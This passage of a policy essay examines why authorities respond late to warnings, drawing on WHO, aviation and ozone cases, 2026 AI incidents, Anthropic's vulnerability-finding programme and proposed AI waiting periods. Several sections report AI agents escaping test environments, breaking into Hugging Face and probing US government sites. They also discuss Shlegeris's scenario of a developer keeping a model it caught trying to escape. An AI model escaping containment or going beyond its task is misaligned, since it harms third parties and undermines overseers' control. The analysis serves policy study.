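The damage a false alarm could do was a reason to wait in all three cases. In 2009 Chan had declared a pandemic of swine flu that turned out to be mild for most people, and European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. Grounding the 737 MAX would have cost Boeing and the airlines a lot of money, and closing businesses in February 2020 would have hurt voters who had never met an infected person. If such measures had worked, nobody would have seen the deaths they prevented. It is easier to show that officials had this motive than that they waited because of it. The WHO documents are the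 best evidence that they did.

Authority was divided in both the Ebola and COVID-19 epidemics. WHO's African office had its own elected director, three governments ran the response to Ebola, and nobody could give orders to them all. In 2020 WHO could declare an emergency, but each country decided what to do about it. Divided authority doesn't explain the FAA's delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, although the agency had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Divided authority even helped in March 2019, because China could ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA.

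In each case, those who would lose from early action had access to the decision makers. The countries that feared the economic effects of an Ebola declaration were themselves WHO members. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on 12 March 2019, but the grounding came the next day, so this pressure can't have been decisive at that point. It may have mattered more in the months before, when the public was paying less attention.

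WHO also lacked a suitable option, because it could only declare an emergency or decline to. The 2015 panel had recommended an intermediate level of alert, but WHO still had none when its committee met in January 2020, and several members complained that the choice was "restrictive and binary". Many governments had too few tests and masks to do much quickly even if they had wanted to. The FAA, however, needed no new plan to ground an aircraft. Its milder step in November, instructing pilots, may have made a stronger one seem less urgent.

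### SARS and the ozone layer

WHO acted faster against severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003. The disease had been spreading in southern China since November 2002, while Chinese officials concealed its extent. On 12 March, after hospital staff had fallen ill in Hong Kong and Hanoi, WHO issued a global alert. Three days later, after about 150 suspected cases had been reported in a week, it called the disease a worldwide threat and told travellers what symptoms to watch for. In April it advised people to postpone unnecessary trips to Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto, among other places. WHO announced on 5 July that the outbreak was over. About 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died.

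WHO had less formal power during the 2003 SARS outbreak than it had during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The international rules in 2003 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the formal emergency procedure came into force in 2007, partly in response to SARS. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the director-general, issued warnings anyway, on weak legal authority. A false alarm would also have done serious, visible harm, and Canadian officials protested angrily about the advice against travel to Toronto.

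SARS and the later epidemics differed in the disease itself as well as in leadership. People with SARS were most infectious when they were already seriously ill, so hospitals could stop its spread by isolating patients. Many people with COVID-19 passed it on before they had symptoms. An equally prompt alert might therefore have achieved much less in 2020.

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a successful treaty to protect the ozone layer, before scientists had settled what caused the large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported the Antarctic loss in 1985, and 24 countries signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. It required countries to cut their use of CFCs by about half, and governments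 later tightened this to a complete phase-out.

Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, much longer than any of the delays described above. The treaty still counts as timely because the damage built up over decades and the critical window was long. It also dealt with several of the causes of delay. Governments could agree to a moderate cut without being certain, because they expected to revise it. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest producer, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986 and was well placed to sell substitutes. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions.

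A comparable agreement on AI would be harder to reach because the most advanced models are their developers' main product, no safer substitute sells as well, and authorities may have only months to act.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Official inquiries and books mostly follow disasters, so failures are heavily overrepresented in the record. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduces an interview with Betts by noting that intelligence successes, such as thwarted attacks, are far more common than failures but get less attention.

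Some successful warnings look like mistakes. Betts cites a problem raised by the historian Avi Shlaim: if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction turns out to be false. Likewise, a regulator who grounds an aircraft model after one crash may never be able to prove that a second would have followed.

Waiting is also sometimes the right decision. Between 2013 and 2015, WHO's committee on Middle East respiratory syndrome, a disease related to SARS, met ten times without recommending an emergency declaration. The disease caused a serious outbreak in South Korea but no pandemic.

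The cases show that warned authorities can act late and suggest why, but a planner can't use them to tell whether a regulator will be late one time in three or one time in thirty. Suppose authorities respond in time to 95 of every 100 serious warnings, and an inquiry follows each of the five failures. Someone who read only the inquiries would find that the authorities were late every time. Studying only failures can also mislead researchers about causes. A researcher who studied only Ebola and COVID-19 might conclude that divided authority alone prevents a fast response, but authority was also divided during SARS, when the response was fast.

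### Governments after the incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, governments could not plausibly claim that they hadn't been warned about AI agents escaping control. The Hugging Face attack had been public since July, and in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents found developer keys for data held by the Department of Education and reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All the information was already public, and OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

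Congress had proposals to consider but passed none. In April, two representatives from different parties had drafted a bill to require safety tests of AI models. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) summary of *New York Times* reporting, the bill was stalled five months later, along with dozens of others. After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a kill switch but could not attract enough interest. The chairman of the House committee responsible said a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027.

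The White House relied on voluntary measures. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) mentions a "morally binding" accord with the industry in September, and the guidance on incidents that three agencies issued in October was also voluntary. The administration had some power to intervene, since it had required Anthropic to suspend access to one model, but it had no general policy of requiring suspensions.

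The EU had legal powers but was unsure how to use them. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, and on 4 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gathered senior officials to discuss AI. Parekh reports that the commissioners were considering tougher rules but feared economic and geopolitical harm if nobody else followed. They had reached no conclusion by late September. A British member of parliament told the *New York Times* that governments think in years rather than weeks or months.

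China's public response was mostly diplomatic. According to Quartz (2026), Xi Jinping presented China in July as the main champion of open-source AI, while Chinese authorities discussed restricting foreign access to their most capable models. Restrictions would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities abroad, but they would also serve China's commercial interests. They would do nothing about an agent escaping from a Chinese laboratory.

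The United States and China agreed in May to begin official talks on AI. They had held none since May 2024, a gap that *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable given the speed of AI development. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials were planning the first talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. At the end of that visit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

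Trump agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers. He later told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He also said that unnamed people wanted to stop US progress because the country was leading China "by a lot". Condon adds that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown.

The agreement is compatible with Trump's remark. Sharing information can shorten the delays in detection and notification, but he objected to acting on the information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports one other result of the summit, an agreement between the leaders to call the technology "super intelligence".

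Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent stressed that this had nothing to do with competition. That may be why they could agree on it, since neither country has to give up any progress in AI.

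Several of the older causes of delay recur here. Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax", so he apparently does not accept the evidence, and he thinks a false alarm would mean losing ground to China. Europe's fear of acting alone resembles the assurance problem between developers. Pressure from those who would lose from intervention applies less clearly, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves asking for a slowdown, whereas Boeing never asked the FAA to ground its aircraft.

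Governments can reply that no one had died and that the incidents had done limited damage. That is a fair reason not to shut down an industry, but a weaker reason to put off less burdensome steps, such as requiring developers to report escapes or to keep a working off switch. Whether the governments are late in the way WHO was in 2014 depends on what happens next and when.

### The postponed EU duties

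Parekh reports that the EU has also delayed some of the AI Act's key rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed moving the start of most duties for these systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The postponement was not a reaction to the summer's incidents, and it would not have changed how the EU handled them, because frontier developers have separate duties. Those duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office's powers to enforce them started on schedule a year later.

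Legislators moved the deadline because the European standards bodies had not finished writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Enforcing the rules anyway would have left companies guessing how to comply. The law itself depended on outside bodies finishing their work on time, and a developer or hospital that had relied on the original dates would have had to change its plans too.

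### Would catching an escaping model be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 essay that developers might keep using a powerful model even after catching it trying to escape. The discovery might not settle whether the model was dangerous, though many people assume it would. In a company meeting Shlegeris imagined, someone would suggest that the model was only imitating stories about rogue AI. Others would say that models often do strange things, that one incident proves little, and that engineers could train the behaviour away. The company would also have reason to keep using the model, because it would be doing valuable work and a competitor would be close behind.

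Each of these replies could be true, so the argument holds even if everyone involved is sensible and honest. It applies Betts's point to a company, where the people in charge hear a correct warning and find a reasonable way to discount it.

OpenAI's decisions to let its hacking test continue in June and to resume testing on 7 July are the closest real case, and they support Shlegeris's view. OpenAI made both decisions before the agents broke into Hugging Face, when the evidence was still internal and no outsider had been harmed.

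OpenAI's later pauses count against the argument, especially the second. In September, an agent escaped from its test environment and did far less damage than was done at Hugging Face, but OpenAI still stopped training its most capable models. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. However, the events of July had made the company cautious, and politicians were watching it closely. A developer that had never had a public disaster might respond more as OpenAI did in June.

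Both pauses were also short, and OpenAI resumed work after improving its security. Shlegeris doubted that developers would give up a model they had caught misbehaving, or slow down for long, and nothing in the pauses shows that they would. The financial pressure to continue is at least as strong as in 2024. Kornbluh points out that Anthropic warned investors it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

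The agents of 2026 are also an imperfect test because, as far as investigators could tell, they broke out to complete their tasks, whereas Shlegeris was concerned with models that want to escape human control. An escape by such a model would be more alarming but harder to prove, because investigators would have to establish the model's motives as well as its actions. Companies might therefore take longer to be convinced, but respond more strongly if they were.

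If Anthropic's halt to general releases lasts for months, it could become better evidence against Shlegeris's view than either of OpenAI's pauses. But the halt doesn't restrict internal use, which would be the hardest use to give up for a company that relied on a model for its own research.

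## Giving defenders time before a dangerous capability spreads

A developer that doubts governments will act in time can go directly to the people who run the vulnerable systems. When it finds a dangerous capability in a new model, it keeps the model private or gives it to a few trusted users, warns those who can protect themselves, and relies on them to fix their systems before anyone else has the same capability. The plan suits cybersecurity best. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender, and a good patch removes the flaw wherever someone installs it, whereas nobody can patch the human body against a new virus in the same way.

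The critical window is the developer's lead, which lasts until another developer or an attacker has an equivalent model. The plan succeeds if

time defenders need < developer's lead

Defenders need time to check a flaw, write a repair and install it. If the dangerous capability spreads before they finish, the plan can still partly succeed, because the systems already repaired are safe from that flaw.

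### Who got Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, or flaws unknown to the software's makers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

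Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense, because one patch from Microsoft can protect every customer that installs it. But most hospitals and water utilities use software that others write, so they had to wait for those patches.

### What the defenders fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

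More is known about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably includes only the flaws already fixed, so the other 455 will probably take longer. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

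The table shows Anthropic's public count for open-source flaws of every severity. The first number of fixes comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The later figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Recorded as fixed |
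|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The gap between the two columns exaggerates the failure. Anthropic counts possible flaws before any person has checked them, and maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 6%. The November total of fixes is also incomplete, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the count omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

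Maintainers fixed about one flaw a day between May and September, but only about one every four days between September and November. Some of that drop may reflect late record-keeping, because Anthropic updates the list in occasional batches. Over the same two months, its models added about 215 possible flaws a day.

People can't check the possible flaws that AI finds fast enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had reviewed about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible flaws its models had found in six months. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic now offers to send willing projects reports that no human has reviewed, which saves its reviewers time but gives the projects' maintainers more to do. VulnCheck found that the maintainers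 of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine.

Companies repairing their own code were much quicker. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies employed engineers and didn't have to negotiate with volunteers.

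### How long the lead lasted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos. The blogger Willison (2026) noted the result on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Two weeks later, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

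Anthropic was still slightly ahead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a simulated attack on a company network with no active defences. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. The new version also completed a harder simulation that no earlier model had completed. But in February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend. A developer one doubling ahead of its rivals would therefore have a lead of less than five months.

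Twenty-three days is a low estimate of the lead, because Anthropic had started scanning software before April and anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-5.5 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. But Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. A criminal who couldn't defeat the safeguards would have to wait for a comparable model with downloadable weights, which could take up to a year. The lead was therefore between a few weeks and about a year, depending on the attacker.

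OpenAI later used a similar plan for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would have access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first. Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

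### Disclosure deadlines and slow installation

Long before AI could find software flaws, security researchers had to decide how much time to give defenders. If they published a flaw at once, attackers could use it before a repair existed, but some software makers did nothing for years if researchers waited for a repair. Since 2014, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has compromised by telling the maker privately and publishing after 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on makers, and it seems to work. In 2019 the team reported that makers had repaired about 96% of flaws within the deadline.

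Anthropic follows the same 90-day convention. If a flaw is fixed before the deadline, Anthropic waits about 45 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. The delay is safe only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and they are more likely to find it as more models become able to. That is a reason to shorten the deadline, but overloaded maintainers are already asking for more time.

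Installing repairs often takes longer than writing them. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be used by attackers. 85% were still open after 30 days, and 8% after a year. Its 2025 report found that organisations had fully fixed only 54% of the flaws it studied in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, with a median time of 32 days. Less urgent repairs probably take longer.

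If writing a patch takes two weeks and half the organisations need another 55 days to install it, half are still exposed after 69 days. That is three times as long as the gap between the Mythos announcement and the GPT-5.5 result. AI may even slow installation by increasing the number of patches that careful customers will want to test. Anthropic mentions that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

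The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed that a good warning can achieve little. On 14 March, Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw, reportedly after a warning from the National Security Agency, which had lost control of a hacking tool that exploited the flaw. Unknown hackers published the tool in April. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out, WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment.

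WannaCry disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. More time would have helped some trusts, but so would a phone call to check that they had installed the patch.

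### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography keeps payments and messages secret and lets computers verify who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

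Defenders already have a replacement in NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch to new methods was under way.

Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the owners of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. It also said, in a joint statement with two other US bodies, that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages are compatible if the danger is some way off and the switch will take just as long. Eight large technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026),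 and British and Australian agencies also urged faster adoption (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their systems several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. So even two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong may need almost seven months. An order President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 for the main steps on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish.

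Nobody outside the companies can calculate how long a lead defenders have, because the companies won't say when they found the weaknesses. Two of them found the weaknesses separately, which suggests a third could too, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The weaknesses have also always existed, so a foreign intelligence agency might have found them years ago, in which case defenders never had a lead.

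### Whether to warn the public early

The best argument for an early public warning is that most defenders, such as regional hospitals, will never receive a private one, and they can't budget for a danger they haven't heard of. The case is especially strong for cryptography, because the right response is to adopt the new standards whatever the weakness turns out to be. When a software flaw has no fix yet, users can do little except switch the program off, so it makes more sense to tell the maker first.

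Early warnings also help attackers, who can learn from even a vague one that there is something worth looking for. They can also lead defenders to make mistakes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that organisations will rush to replace their cryptography without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and that important systems will fail during the change. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still move quickly.

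Soghoian concludes that the public needs more information, because rumours spread when officials say so little. Soghoian also thinks that independent cryptographers should be briefed and free to speak, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. The argument for telling the public more is persuasive when it concerns which systems to replace first and how soon, but less so when it concerns the weaknesses themselves, because a description precise enough to end the rumours might also help an attacker.

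Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried announcing each flaw within a week of reporting it to the product's maker. The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the date its 90-day deadline ends, but leaves out technical details. Users then know that a fix is coming and can set aside time to install it.

A developer may lose credibility if it warns of a danger and no visible disaster follows. VulnCheck suspected that Glasswing was partly marketing, and found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. But a flaw usually gets a public record when a repair is ready, so defenders had already dealt with most of those 442. They are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the unrepaired flaws are.

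### Who cannot act in time

Some defenders won't be ready no matter how early they hear about a dangerous capability. Abandoned software has no maintainer to warn, and many active projects can't handle the vulnerability reports they already get. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes its service as built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the projects furthest behind will benefit least.

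Other defenders have equipment they can't update, such as an old hospital scanner or a factory controller. The NSA's guidance suggests that larger versions of established algorithms may serve as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible, but some owners will have to buy new hardware. Until then, they can disconnect a machine or limit its network access. Anthropic also recommends multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, which improve security even when a repair is late.

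Advance notice can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting such data now to read once they can decrypt it. Switching to the new encryption standards protects messages sent afterwards, but a medical record intercepted in 2024 keeps its old encryption and may still be sensitive in 2035.

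## Designing plans that survive delay

A planner may not be able to make a hospital install a repair sooner or a regulator answer letters, but can still set the plan's default, which is what happens while everyone waits. Changing the default may take only one sentence. A planner can also start earlier, approve the response in advance, give more than one actor the power to act, prepare a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone else, and rehearse the plan.

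### When silence permits and when it forbids

Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the competition agencies and then usually wait 30 days, after which they may merge if neither agency has acted. An agency that needs more time can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them, but this happens in only a few per cent of deals. The agencies can also sue after a merger, although undoing one is difficult. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to reverse the purchase, and lost in November 2025.

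A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the drug stays off the market if the agency is slow to act. Before 1962, a company could start selling 60 days after applying unless the agency intervened. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof of danger but thought the evidence of safety was poor. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. A busier or less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. Congress changed the default in 1962.

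The new default made patients wait longer for good drugs, and both patients and manufacturers pressed the FDA to hurry. Since 1992 the agency has worked to target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before those dates were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. It is still reasonable to worry about deadlines, because a reviewer with full power to refuse a drug may find it hard to keep withholding approval.

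In the United States, no federal agency currently has to approve the training or release of AI models, so both can go ahead if the government does nothing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that frontier models should need federal approval before release. CAISI, the federal testing centre since renamed CAISSI, would decide whether each model is safe enough. With its present small budget, the centre would probably keep developers waiting for a long time or approve models it had barely examined.

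The agency would also have difficulty establishing that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one researcher who wants tests that would convince officials a model is dangerous, and others who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". But the UK AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If the agency had to certify safety before release, it would have to refuse every advanced model or lower its standard until some could pass.

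The choice is harder for training, because a run lasts for weeks and can become dangerous partway through. If no answer from the assessor means the run can continue, agents may attack another company before the review is finished. If it means the run must stop, thousands of expensive chips sit idle and the pressure to approve grows every day. OpenAI has nevertheless moved towards the stricter default. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that its founders want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

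A sensible compromise is to let a developer that has received no answer take only the steps it can undo. It could offer its model to a few vetted customers through its own servers, but could not publish the weights. This limits the damage without eliminating it, because the developer can withdraw access in an hour but cannot reverse an attack that a customer has already carried out.

### Amodei's waiting period

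Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable frontier model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Separately, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

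Amodei wants to prevent a situation in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human understanding the result. A waiting period after each generation slows this process most, in proportion, when it would otherwise be fastest. If each generation took 30 days to build, four would take 120 days, and a 60-day wait after each would triple the total to 360. If each took 300 days, the same wait would add only a fifth to the total.

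Suppose that on day 90 the outside testers have found something odd and need another month. As Amodei words it, the waiting period ends automatically, so the company could start using the model for research on day 91 unless the agency had extended the wait or the government had blocked the model. Congress could prevent this by writing into the law that the tests must be complete before research use begins.

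Unfinished assessments would probably be common. At least two of METR's reviews in 2026 came out more than 90 days after the date of their evidence. Evaluators inside a company should be faster, but Anthropic's wait, adopted as an experiment, is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap as a sign of commercial pressure. In the delay model with four stages averaging 7 days each, a response has about a one in seven chance of finishing within 14 days.

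A law could make the extension automatic. If the assessment was unfinished on the last day, the law would extend the wait by 30 days at a time, up to perhaps 180 days. After that, a named official would have to decide publicly whether to allow the use. Days when the developer owed the testers information would not count, so a company could not gain by being slow. This would prevent use by default without letting the assessor delay indefinitely, although an official facing a public deadline might feel the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers.

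Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Liability matters most when a company may proceed if it gets no answer within a waiting period, because it could still have to pay for the consequences. But liability would not deter a company from taking risks so large that it could never pay for the damage.

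Several critics think the proposal is too weak. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 and assumed, in the proposal's favour, that it covered every small improvement to a model. In its projections, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. The group supports a waiting period but thinks many years of slowdown are needed, which would require an agreement with China.

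*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to stopping a company only when outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Since nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while under great pressure to approve. They might also favour some companies, or stop development for so long that an adversary got ahead. Westover prefers a fixed rule, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research. These objections apply much more to Amodei's blocking power than to the waiting period, which is a shorter version of Westover's rule.

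VandeHei and Allen quote David Sacks's argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot. That is a good reason to exempt small models from audits and resident evaluators. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which applies only to frontier models with much greater capabilities and mainly delays their developers.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay in September, asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposal partly answers this by giving the government power to block a model, but the whole scheme then depends on institutions that Amodei considers slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the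 Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay.

### Starting earlier

A margin is time deliberately added between the trigger and the point when the response becomes useless. In the four-stage model, moving the trigger 15 days earlier raises the chance of meeting a 30-day window from 62% to 88%. Reaching 95% takes about 24 days of margin and reaching 99% takes about 40, so the last few percentage points require the most extra days per point.

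An earlier trigger causes more false alarms. Suppose an early sign of danger is right one time in five, and each response stops a team's work for a week. The company loses four weeks to false alarms for every real danger it catches. It might accept this for one experiment but not for its largest training run, so a planner should attach less disruptive responses to early signs and save the more disruptive ones for better evidence.

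Time margins also tend to disappear, because people who know they have 45 days instead of 30 may start later. A plan can make it harder to start late by requiring a small piece of work immediately after the trigger, such as sending the regulator a one-page notice within two days.

### Approving the response in advance

A pre-authorised response is an action that someone has approved before its trigger occurs, so nobody has to make a new decision when it does. In the four-stage model, removing the decision stage raises the chance of finishing within 30 days from 62% to about 80%, as much as instant detection would.

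American stock exchanges have a rule that halts trading automatically in a crash, so no official has to judge whether the panic is bad enough. When the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading generally stops for 15 minutes. At 13% it stops for another 15, and at 20% it ends for the day. The rule stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The exchanges had used a market-wide halt only once before, in 1997. On 16 March 2020, the halt began within seconds of the opening.

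The halts gave traders time to think, but they did not remove the cause of the fall, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March. An automatic response can also make matters worse. China introduced trading halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The thresholds were so close together that traders had reason to sell before the second one closed the market. On 7 January trading ended within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

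Governments and aid agencies have used the same idea for floods. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh met conditions that United Nations agencies had set in advance. The UN's emergency fund released about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent roughly $53 to each of about 23,000 households before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that had not received the money. Three months later, they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

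The study shows that an automatic payment can work, but not how much more early money helps than the same money sent two months later, because the comparison households got no payment. A false alarm would have done little harm, because poor families could have used the $53 whether or not the river flooded, but a mistaken halt to AI training would have no similar benefit.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a badly chosen trigger. The bank sold them in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Investors earned high interest and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, these included at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak, at least 20 deaths in a second country, and a fast enough rise in cases.

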